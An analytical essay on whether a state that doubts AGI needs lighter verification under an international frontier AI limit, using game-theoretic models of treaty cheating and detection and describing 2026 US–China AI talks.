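# Cheating incentives and verification needs when one party to an AI agreement discounts AGI

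## Frontier limits and the state that doubts AGI

A frontier limit is an agreed cap on the most advanced AI development, for example on the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model. No two states have yet agreed to one. The people who propose such limits mostly expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and they fear either the system itself or the power it would give to whoever builds it first. Rival governments need not share that expectation. Call a government that expects AGI soon, and expects great power or great danger from it, the believing state. The doubting state thinks AGI unlikely, distant or of little value. (A state's "belief" is shorthand for the view on which its leaders act; its generals and its economists may hold quite different ones.)

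A state that believes in AGI and one that doubts it could still sign the same limit. The doubting state might gladly trade away something it never much wanted, or it might want a limit for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as unemployment or cyberattacks. The believing state would then have to decide how closely to check a partner that says it has no interest in AGI.

### What a limit would restrict

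*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence very quickly.

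The draft sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and sets no conditions below 10²². These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered both of these 2025 models. People could keep using existing models.

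Outsiders may be able to count a developer's chips, though they cannot count the operations those chips perform. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised processors, and the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low because even a few chips can do a lot of training. An H100 running at half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 would reach the draft's lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A developer with 130 chips could reach the upper threshold in three months, but would need about 13,000 to perform a hundred times as many operations in the same period. A small violation is therefore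 much easier to hide than a large one, and its value depends on what the violator wants it for.

Counting chips is not enough, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of 2026 would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier, more than twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It outlaws work that advances general AI capabilities or would undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. This is a lot to ask of a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry.

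The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council that governs the agreement and can admit others, and the coalition around them would aim to include every country. The drafters aim this wide because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries without global enforcement. States that stay out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

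The drafters believe artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a serious danger and write for readers who agree. They rely on a coalition that is "very ASI-concerned", and they concede that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. They expect governments to become willing once their leaders understand the danger. That could happen in one country and not the other, and the draft offers little guidance on how its checks should differ in that case.

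### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Discussions of checking tend to conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement, which cost different amounts and can fail separately. Monitoring is collecting information about what the other party does. Unilateral monitoring, such as by satellite or espionage, needs no help from the monitored state. Cooperative monitoring needs that state's permission, for example to let inspectors into a data centre or to install a device there. Verification is using monitoring and agreed procedures to judge whether a party complies. Enforcement is what the other parties do once they have judged that it does not.

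Suppose a satellite picture shows a new windowless building with a very large power supply. Taking the picture is monitoring. The rival government may then ask for an inspection, listen to the explanation and conclude that the building houses undeclared AI chips rather than an aluminium smelter. That is verification. Imposing sanctions in response is enforcement. "Lighter" checking could mean fewer pictures and fewer inspectors, or the same pictures and more willingness to accept that the building is a smelter. Only the former reduces intrusion on the monitored state. Intrusion can leak sensitive information, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own plan.

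Verification in this kind of agreement is mainly for finding covert projects, meaning secret AI development that breaks the limit. The detection probability is the chance that someone finds the violation before the project succeeds, since finding it afterward may help very little. A state can also break the limit openly, by announcing that it is leaving and switching its chips to training. Inspections can't prevent that, so the other side's protection is the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to go from compliance to a capability the limit was meant to prevent.

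The draft lets existing chips keep running under supervision so that people keep the benefits of present AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this could leave the breakout time too short. If the parties instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters chose to keep the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce, would be enough. Since that choice depends partly on strong verification, anyone who proposes relaxing it for a state that doubts AGI needs to explain what will replace it.

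### Four ways to discount AGI

A lack of motive might replace it. A state's valuation is what it thinks it would gain by having AI beyond the limit. Its temptation to cheat is the gain it expects from a secret violation, minus the violation's cost, before counting any punishment. If the valuation is low enough, the temptation is negative, and a covert project would waste money even without monitoring.

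A low valuation can come from several places, though, and a rough formula keeps them apart:

V = U + p × dᵗ × (B − D)

Here V is the valuation, and U is what AI beyond the limit is worth to the state even if AGI never comes. The remaining terms make up the part that depends on AGI: p is the probability that continued development produces it, t is the number of years until it does, d is the weight (below 1) that the state gives to a benefit one year away compared with the same benefit now, B is the advantage AGI would bring, and D is the harm it would do to the state that built it. "Discounting AGI" can refer to any of four beliefs, each of which gives the state a different reason to comply.

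- AGI is improbable (p is small). The state complies because it expects to give up something that would never have existed.
- AGI is distant (t is large). The state complies because the limit costs it little in the years its present leaders care about.
- AGI would bring little power (B is small). The state complies because even a successful cheat would gain no decisive lead, so there is no race to win.
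- AGI would be too dangerous to want (D is large). The state complies because it would itself be a victim of its own violation.

A state that expects AGI to arrive late and a state that thinks it unlikely can value AGI equally today and still behave differently later. Suppose the first state is certain AGI is 28 years off and multiplies its value by 0.9 for each year of delay. Since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.05, it values AGI today about as much as a state that sees a 5% chance of getting it at once. Ten years into the agreement, 18 years remain, and 0.9¹⁸ is about 0.15, so the first state is more tempted to cheat even though its forecast hasn't changed. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last decades if necessary, which is long enough for this change to matter.

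A government that finds AGI too dangerous to want fully believes in AGI, and counts as a doubter only because it places little value on owning one. Its restraint may depend on what its rival does. The draft mentions Elon Musk, who has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" but runs a company, xAI, that builds it, reasoning that the race would go on without him. One businessman is weak evidence about governments, but a government could similarly decide that if someone will build AGI regardless, it would rather do so itself than leave it to a rival. Fear of AGI keeps a state within a limit only while it thinks the other side is complying too, so this kind of doubter will want substantial verification of its rival's compliance.

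The term U weakens the case for relying on a state's doubts about AGI instead of inspections. All four beliefs concern the part of the formula that depends on AGI, so none of them reduces U.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China now discuss AI at the highest level but have not agreed to limit it. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, they agreed to set up shared guardrails for the most powerful models, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The September summit in Washington produced something more modest. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet on two results: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which each side can contact the other about AI incidents.

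China confirmed both in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence notice from the state news agency. The notice called the subject artificial intelligence, though the White House said both sides had agreed on Trump's preferred name, "super intelligence". These terms reveal little about what either government expects. The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report.

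American officials have also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fullest description of the dialogue's agenda, in the same article, comes from a November 10 speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command.

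Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On November 20, Bessent announced that both leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This rule would restrict how AI is used but leave each country free to train whatever it likes. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

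The US and China kept competing around the time of the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same Monday, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. It also reports that Bessent argued American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that the new dialogue had held a formal session. None of the reported terms includes a cap on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect anything.

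A frontier limit between these two countries, or any other pair, is therefore still at the design stage, and there are two competing views on how to design one when one party discounts AGI. The first is that a state that sees little in AGI has little reason to cheat, so light checking is enough and the state that believes in AGI should not endanger a deal by demanding more. The second is that outsiders cannot be sure what a government really believes, what else it wants from frontier AI or how long its doubts will last, so thorough checking is more necessary when a government professes doubt.

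## The case that a doubting state needs less checking

Pessimism about AI treaties usually starts with two governments that both badly want AGI. Each would gain so much from a secret lead that only near-certain detection could deter it. If one of the two is a doubting state, much of that problem seems to go away. The argument for checking such a state lightly runs as follows:

1. A state secretly breaks a limit only if it expects to come out ahead.
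2. The less it stands to gain, the lower the detection probability that will deter it.
3. A doubting state thinks it has little to gain from AI beyond the limit.
4. Checks are costly, and a believing state that insists on more of them than deterrence requires may lose the agreement.

The believing state should therefore accept lighter checks on a doubting partner than on another believer. This argument is a reconstruction, since several authors hold parts of it but none of those discussed here draws the conclusion.

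In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) used a model of arms agreements in general to prove that a deal needs more monitoring when the violator is more tempted to cheat.

A state that doubts AGI has little to gain from cheating, almost by definition. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in passing in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state would have no motive to race for superintelligence if it did not know that superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, though they assume for the rest of the paper that states do know. In a model of the AGI race from the research organisation RAND, a government's choice to speed up similarly depends on the benefits and risks it perceives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, gave China as a real example of a doubter. They argued that it was not racing to AGI, since most of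 its influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and its leaders were busy spreading existing AI through the economy. They saw this as an opening for cooperation with the United States, but did not suggest that anyone should check China less.

A doubter may also be the hardest state to persuade to accept inspectors. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes governments' acceptance of nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to their strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A government that thinks AGI is a fantasy has no comparable reason to open its data centres. Finke doesn't consider such a government, because he assumes that the parties to an AI agreement hold similar beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. If the doubter has the least motive to cheat and is also the most likely to reject an agreement over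 heavy checks, insisting on them doesn't seem worth the risk.

People who design verification tend to plan for a state that expects a lot from AGI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) allows for a government that spends billions of dollars on a covert project, and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks, because the benefits of a violation may appear very large. A government that expects nothing from AGI would not spend that money on it.

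### Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states, A and B, bargaining over something they both want, such as territory. B can try to arm itself, and A can watch and respond. In an AI agreement with a doubting partner, A would be the believing state and B the doubting one.

The game proceeds in rounds. A begins each round either by taking a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game, or by offering B a settlement. B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides in secret whether to try to arm. A successful attempt becomes public at once, because B wants to use its new strength in the bargaining. After a failed attempt B can try again, but A may have noticed. The symbols are:

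- k: what one attempt to arm costs B.
- λ: the chance that an attempt succeeds in that round.
- τ: the chance that A detects an attempt through unilateral monitoring alone.
- δ: the weight, below 1, that both states give to the next round compared with the present one.
- Wₙ and W: what B would get out of a conflict with its new arms (Wₙ) and without them (W).
- P: what B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses.
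- S: the surplus, which is everything the two states save between them by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict.

In a deal, A offers B a better settlement for as long as B refrains from arming, and withdraws it on learning that B has cheated. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition under which such a deal can work without any inspectors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wₙ − P) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, discounted by one round, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose by trying. S is the largest reward A can offer, since A would abandon a deal that required more. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds (probability λ), because A then finds out, or if the attempt fails and A notices (probability τ(1 − λ)). The deal is possible when this expected loss is at least as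 large as the temptation. This implies Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 1, which states that the two states reach a deal without inspections exactly when A can watch B well enough from outside to offset B's temptation.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that k = 0.1, λ = 0.05, δ = 0.95 and S = 1. If success would gain B 16 units (Wₙ − P = 16), A must detect an attempt with a probability of about 0.68 in each round. If success would gain B 8 units, a probability of 0.26 is enough. If it would gain B only 3, A needs no monitoring, because B's prospect of losing its reward after a success outweighs its small expected gain.

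Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically proficient state that could agree to keep either no nuclear weapons or a hundred. The hundred-weapon limit needs less monitoring, because a few secret extra bombs change the balance of power much less when the state already has a hundred.

A government that thinks AGI is improbable assigns a small value to λ in the condition, and one that thinks AGI would bring little power assigns a small value to Wₙ − P. Either doubt reduces the temptation to cheat, so the deal can hold with worse monitoring.

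A believing state should be careful about relying on this result. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know everything about the game except whether B is trying to arm. In their model, A therefore knows exactly how tempted B is, which is what a believing state would most want to know about a doubter. They also assume that A will find out if B succeeds in arming. That makes sense if B wants to bargain with a new weapon, but a state that used forbidden AI to break into foreign networks would have good reason to hide it, and A could not count on finding out.

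The quality of unilateral monitoring also matters. Coe and Vaynman's main example of a deal without inspections is the naval treaties between the world wars, which capped large warships. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. AI may be much harder to monitor from outside. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so alike that monitors would have to pry into both economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about monitoring superintelligence, because they expect that building it would require enormous, visible data centres. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, τ is small for AI, and a deal without inspections needs a partner with very little temptation to cheat.

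### How much detection deters a doubter

A simpler calculation leaves out the bargaining. Suppose a state decides once whether to start a covert project. The project costs c, whether or not anyone finds it. If it stays hidden, the state gains V, its valuation of AI beyond the limit. If someone finds it, the state gains nothing and loses a further L through sanctions or other penalties. Let p now stand for the detection probability, and no longer for the chance that AGI arrives. The state cheats if

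(1 − p)V − pL − c > 0

Rearranging this shows that the state complies when p is at least (V − c)/(V + L). With c = 10 and L = 40, the results are:

| Valuation (V) | Temptation (V − c) | Detection probability that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.95 |

Suppose two governments would each value an AGI at 1,000 if they could have it now, and neither sees any other use for AI beyond the limit. The first is certain that a covert project would produce AGI almost at once, so it values the project at 1,000, and its rival needs a 95% chance of catching it. The second gives the project a 1 in 50 chance of success, so it values the project at 20, and its rival needs only a 17% chance of catching it.

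Most of the reduction in the required detection probability comes at low valuations of AGI. Cutting the valuation from 1,000 to 100 removes nine-tenths of the motive to cheat but lowers the required probability only from 0.95 to 0.64. A state would therefore have to be nearly indifferent to AGI, not just mildly sceptical, to need much less checking.

The same arithmetic can test an argument from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. In its *Plan A* scenario, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence and later pause frontier development. The group put the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough at less than 10%, and concluded that such a project would not be worth starting. That conclusion depends on how much a state values success. If the chance is set at 10% and every failure counts as a detection,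 then p = 0.9 and cheating pays for any state that values success at more than 460. A state that values success at 100 would not cheat, while one that values it at 1,000 would expect to gain 54 by trying. The group's conclusion is therefore safer for a doubting state than for two powers that have paused because they expect superintelligence.

Gan (2026) gets a similar result in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a game designed for AI. Two countries agree to pause frontier development, and each can secretly carry on. In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Compared with complying, a country gains 0.7 if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time, because both then go back to racing. The required detection probability is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

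Gan assumes that both countries are always tempted to cheat, but the payoff formulas can also describe a country that is less tempted. In the example, each country assigns a value of 4 to strategic control over AI, meaning the power it would have over its rival. If one country's value drops to 3 with everything else unchanged, the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 32% to 21%, and at 2 it is no longer tempted.

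These percentages are enough to make cheating a bad bet, but they usually would not stop a state that cheated anyway. As Gan points out, a breakout at the 32% threshold would still succeed 68% of the time. In the simpler example, a state thought to have a valuation of 20 that tried anyway would succeed five times in six. With light checks, the believing state relies mostly on the other government deciding that cheating isn't worth it. If it has misjudged how that government weighs the costs and benefits, the checks are unlikely to protect it.

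The simple formula also assumes that the state always spends the full amount c and gains V only if nobody finds the project. Deterrence requires a higher p if detection comes so late that the violator keeps part of its gain. It also requires a higher p if the state can spend gradually and stop once it is caught, because cheating is then cheaper.

### Doubt also weakens the penalty

The table sets the penalty L at 40 for every state, which makes the case for light checking look stronger than it is. A larger penalty can make up for poor detection. With L = 400, a state with a valuation of 100 needs a detection probability of only 0.18 instead of 0.64. But a doubting state may care less than a believing one about the most natural penalty.

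In Gan's game, and often in Coe and Vaynman's, the penalty for cheating is that the deal ends and the other side resumes its own build-up. A government that expects AGI would fear this, but one that thinks AGI is a fantasy may not mind its rival wasting money on it. In the extreme case where L = 0, a state with a valuation of 20 needs a detection probability of 0.5, three times the figure in the table, because it is just as tempted to cheat but has less to lose if the deal ends.

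The account of stability in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has the same difficulty. It compares a defector's improved chance of winning the AI race with the reductions in risk that both sides lose when an agreement breaks down. A doubting state puts a low value on winning, which favours compliance, but it may put an equally low value on the reductions in risk, which weakens its reason to comply.

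Katzke and Futerman come closest to concluding that light checks are enough. They write that verification "does not need to be perfect" because they think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous to everyone in it that each state would rather hold back, provided it thinks the other is holding back too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state then prefers restraint as long as it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival is complying, so verification only has to keep its confidence above that level. This argument applies to a government that takes the danger seriously. A government that doubts superintelligence altogether has no reason to fear the race, so it would have to hold back out of indifference.

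A believing state could respond with penalties that would hurt the other side regardless of its views on AGI, such as trade sanctions or the loss of access to foreign chips. This would bring L back to roughly the table's value of 40. The believing state can therefore check a doubter lightly only if it can credibly threaten such penalties, and threatening to resume its own AI programme would not be enough.

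### Why limit a state that would not arm?

At the top of the table, where V = 10, a state would comply without any checks, but it would also stay below the limit without an agreement. So it is unclear what the believing state gains from having that state sign.

Neither Coe and Vaynman's model nor Gan's applies to the most thorough doubter, the state for which light checking looks safest. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman assume that k < δλ(Wₙ − W), which means that B would find arming worth the cost without a deal. Otherwise B would never arm and nobody would need a deal, a possibility they drop as "uninteresting". Gan likewise assumes that both countries would push ahead if there were no agreement.

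The models do allow for an agreement that needs little checking when a state is only slightly tempted to arm, but the range is narrow. In the made-up numbers used above for Coe and Vaynman's condition, suppose B would get the same from a collapsed deal as from a conflict without new arms, so that P = W. B would then never arm if its gain from success were below about 2.1, and A would need some monitoring if that gain were above about 3.1. In between, B would arm without a deal but would keep to an unmonitored one, because it would value the reward for compliance more than the arms. A government with a mild interest in frontier AI might be in this position, in which case the agreement would achieve something and light checks would be enough. But the believing state would have to know its partner's temptation quite precisely, since a gain of 2 makes the agreement unnecessary and a gain of 8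 makes it unsafe without monitoring.

A promise not to build AI beyond the limit adds little if the doubting state would never have done so anyway. The promise matters mainly if the believing state has misread its partner or the partner later changes its mind. In both cases, the doubter values AGI more than it seemed to at the signing. If negotiators set the level of checking by how much they think the doubter values AGI now, they design the checks for the situation in which the promise was never needed. This is a serious problem for the argument that low temptation justifies light checks.

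The best reply is that an agreement also binds the believing state, which would otherwise race, so the deal's main benefit may be that state's own restraint. Coe and Vaynman's appendix gives this some formal support. They extend the model so that both states can arm, and find that the surplus from a deal must then outweigh the combined temptations of both states to cheat. A state's temptation counts for more when the other state monitors it badly. A partner with little temptation needs little of the surplus, which leaves more to reward the other. They also mention deals in which only one state refrains from arming. An agreement between a believer and a confirmed doubter might work that way in practice, whatever its text says.

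A state that doubts AGI could want such a deal because the deal would hold back a state that believes in it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that slowing American progress could be a goal in itself for China. The commenter added that China could sign for this reason and still run a covert project, so a doubter's reason for signing does not guarantee that it will comply.

If the agreement exists mainly to restrain the believer, most of the checking must be directed at the believer. In the simple example, the doubter needs a 95% chance of catching the believer cheating, while the believer needs only a 17% chance of catching the doubter. A treaty that used those numbers would send many more inspectors into the believer's country than into the doubter's. In Gan's game, however, both countries accept the same intensity of monitoring, and the more tempted one determines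 how high it must be, so the doubter would be checked as heavily as the believer despite its indifference. Checking the doubter lightly therefore requires unequal inspections, and the government that most wants the agreement would have to accept more of them.

The believer would also need to fear being caught. In Gan's game, a country's threat to resume its own programme after discovering a violation is credible only if it prefers resuming to holding back. With the numbers in the example, it must value strategic control at more than about 2.7 to prefer resuming. A doubter that values control less than that would not start racing because its rival had cheated, and the rival would know this. The doubter would need some other penalty, such as cutting off trade, to hold the believer to the deal.

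## The case that doubt about beliefs calls for more checking

Every calculation so far depends on the believing state knowing how much its rival values AGI. In practice it can only estimate this from speeches, budgets and intelligence, much of which the rival can influence. People who want thorough checks can grant that a government with no interest in AGI would not cheat, and still ask how the believing state can tell that it is dealing with one.

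### What the checking state stands to lose

How much the checking state should spend on detection depends on its partner's valuation and on the harm, H, it expects from undetected cheating. A believing state estimates H from its own view of AGI, so its partner's scepticism does little to reduce H. If a sceptical government secretly trained a forbidden model to break into foreign networks, and the model turned out to be an AGI, the believing state would be in as much danger as if the government had meant to build one.

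Suppose H is 1,000, and the partner is either a true doubter that would never cheat or a state with a valuation of 100. In the simple example, the second kind of partner cheats unless the detection probability is at least 0.64. Suppose also that monitoring good enough to reach that probability costs 20. Without it, the believing state loses 1,000 if its partner is the second kind. Monitoring is therefore worth its cost if the chance of facing such a partner exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%, so the believing state could skip it only if it were at least 98% sure that its partner was a true doubter.

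Starting from light checks instead of none hardly changes the answer. Suppose light checks cost 5 and have a 17% chance of detecting cheating. A state with a valuation of 100 would still cheat and would succeed five times in six, for an expected loss of 833. Better monitoring costs another 15, so it is worthwhile once the chance that the partner is such a state exceeds 1.8%.

This reasoning justifies only limited checking. Deterring a secret believer with a valuation of 1,000 requires a detection probability of 0.95, which might cost 80. Under the existing checks, which have a detection probability of 0.64, such a state would cheat successfully about 36% of the time. Spending another 60 would prevent an expected loss of 357 if the partner is a secret believer, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds about 17%. Insisting on inspectors may also drive the partner away. If it adds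 a 10% chance that the partner walks out, and the believing state would suffer a loss of 300 without the agreement, the expected cost of the 0.64 checks rises from 20 to 50. The chance of facing a secret believer needed to justify them then rises from 2% to 5%. In a more fragile negotiation, light checks could be the better choice.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, derived a similar rule for a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests. The checking state measures each test with an imperfect instrument and decides how high a reading must be before it accuses its partner. A low threshold catches more violations but produces more false accusations, which are the only cost of checking in the model. The partner may be a complier, which never cheats, a violator, which always does, or a deterrable state, which cheats unless detection is good enough. If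 the checking state can rule out a violator, checking pays when the probability of a deterrable partner exceeds

(chance of a false accusation) × (cost of a false accusation ÷ loss from an undetected violation)

If the chance of a false accusation is 10%, a false accusation causes a loss of 200, and an undetected violation causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold is again 2%.

Slightly underestimating the partner's valuation does much more harm than slightly overestimating it. In Weissenberger's model, checks that are a little too strict lead to a few extra false accusations, but cheating is not deterred at all if they are a little too lax, so Weissenberger thought it natural to err on the strict side. In the simple example, checks that just deter a state with a valuation of 20 fail against one with a valuation of 25, which takes a detection probability of 23% to deter.

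In the model, checking is also not worthwhile when nothing would deter the other state and catching it would not limit the damage, or when the other state is almost certainly a complier. The second case was relevant in January 1991, when some American analysts wanted less emphasis on verification because the Soviet Union's power and intentions seemed to have changed. Weissenberger's results supported them if they were right about the change, but it was uncertain how long the change would last.

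States have previously based their demands for verification on what they themselves had at stake. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent decades working out verification before states would agree. Harack and colleagues expect that states may likewise insist on robust checks in any major AI agreement, because the technology could matter so much strategically.

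By the same arithmetic, a doubting state has little reason to ask for checks. If it thinks its rival's AGI project is a waste of money, it may estimate its loss from undetected cheating at only 15. Monitoring that costs 20 is then not worth buying, even if the rival is certain to cheat. But the rival, which believes in AGI, is the state more tempted to cheat. If each government got the inspections it was willing to pay for, most of the inspectors would go to the country with less reason to cheat.

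A doubting state's indifference may even make the believing state more tempted to cheat. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks war, because rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival, but they make an exception for rivals that do not realise how much superintelligence matters. A believing state therefore has less to fear from breaking the limit if its partner neither watches nor reacts. The doubting state might not mind, since it expects the project to fail. But other countries that think the doubting state might be wrong have reason to want checks on the believing state that the doubting state never requested.

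### Why a profession of doubt proves little

A doubting government might try to settle the matter by saying that it does not believe in AGI. Game theorists would call this cheap talk, because making the statement requires no sacrifice and does not commit the government to anything. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) is the classic account of why rivals find it hard to trust such statements. It shows that rational states almost always have some settlement they would both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to find it, partly because each has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

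*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves when cheap talk conveys no information. One player sends a free message, and then both choose how to act. Every kind of sender, friendly or hostile, wants the receiver to cooperate more. A hostile sender therefore prefers whichever message a friendly sender would use, and the receiver learns nothing. If governments that dismiss AGI get light inspections, a government that secretly wants AGI has even more reason to dismiss it than a sincere doubter does. A state that believes in AGI and gave its partner a 10% chance of secretly wanting it before hearing the partner dismiss it should still give it 10% afterwards.

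Bargaining gives states another reason to feign indifference. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that a government that seems too eager for arms control invites demands for concessions in other disputes. A state that badly wants a frontier limit because it fears AGI may therefore pretend to be unconcerned. Conversely, a state that sincerely doubts AGI might exaggerate its interest in it to get more compensation from a rival that is offering some for giving it up.

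Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled a crisis in which the threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, for example by seeking new allies, building arms or attacking first. The adversary's statements can then change what the threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions. A plausible reason is that revealing hostility is risky because it can provoke those responses. By this logic, outsiders should take a government more seriously when it admits to wanting AGI than when it denies it, because the admission may bring inspectors and export controls, a risk that professed doubt does not carry.

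Even a sincere statement can be ambiguous. "We think the talk of AGI is overblown" could mean that AGI would bring little power, a belief that reduces the temptation to cheat, or little danger, a belief that increases it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that a state that thinks the risk is fairly low may decide to race ahead, because a developer keeps most of the benefits of advanced AI while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone.

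A government can be more convincing if it does something that a liar would be reluctant to do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, review several kinds of costly signal that the United States could use to reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival with powerful AI. One kind, called tying hands, attaches a penalty to breaking a promise, for instance by making the promise in public so that a leader who breaks it loses face. Other signals require a sacrifice whatever happens later. A state that doubts AGI could use the same methods to show that its doubt is sincere. It might sell surplus chips or close a research programme, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for a government that saw no future in AGI than for one that secretly wanted it.

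The potential gains from AI make such signals harder to rely on. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state could send reassuring signals and wait if it expected powerful AI to bring it enormous gains. In the simple example, a state with a valuation of 100 expects to gain about 67 from cheating under checks with a 17% chance of detection, while a state with a valuation of 1,000 expects to gain about 817. A signal that requires a loss of 20 would therefore expose neither, because both would accept that loss in exchange for light checks. A sincere doubter might refuse, since lighter inspections might protect only a few of its secrets. To separate the two, the signal must hurt the secret believer far more than the doubter. Giving up advanced chips comes closest, but a doubter would also be reluctant to do so because the chips are useful for ordinary AI.

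Patell and Guest add that leaders and their aims change. A government can send an honest signal today without committing its successors.

### Planning for a capable cheat

Researchers who design verification mostly avoid the question of what a state believes. In *Mechanisms to Verify*, Scher and Thiergart ask readers to judge each measure against the most capable states, which would have physical access to the chips. They want measures to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years. They accept that weaker measures could still help in combination. The monitored state may have to take part in the checks, but Scher and Thiergart do not assume that it tells the truth, and they aim to make it difficult for the state to lie without getting caught.

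The Oxford study rests on four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so checks must cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given number of chips may soon do much more.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work, so checks must protect the secrets involved.

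All four concern what a state could do or hide. As for what it wants, Harack and colleagues borrow the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography: "they'll cheat if they can get away with it." They leave out agreements that are solely about declared beliefs or intentions, because nobody can verify these. That would exclude a treaty clause in which a government affirmed that it had no interest in AGI.

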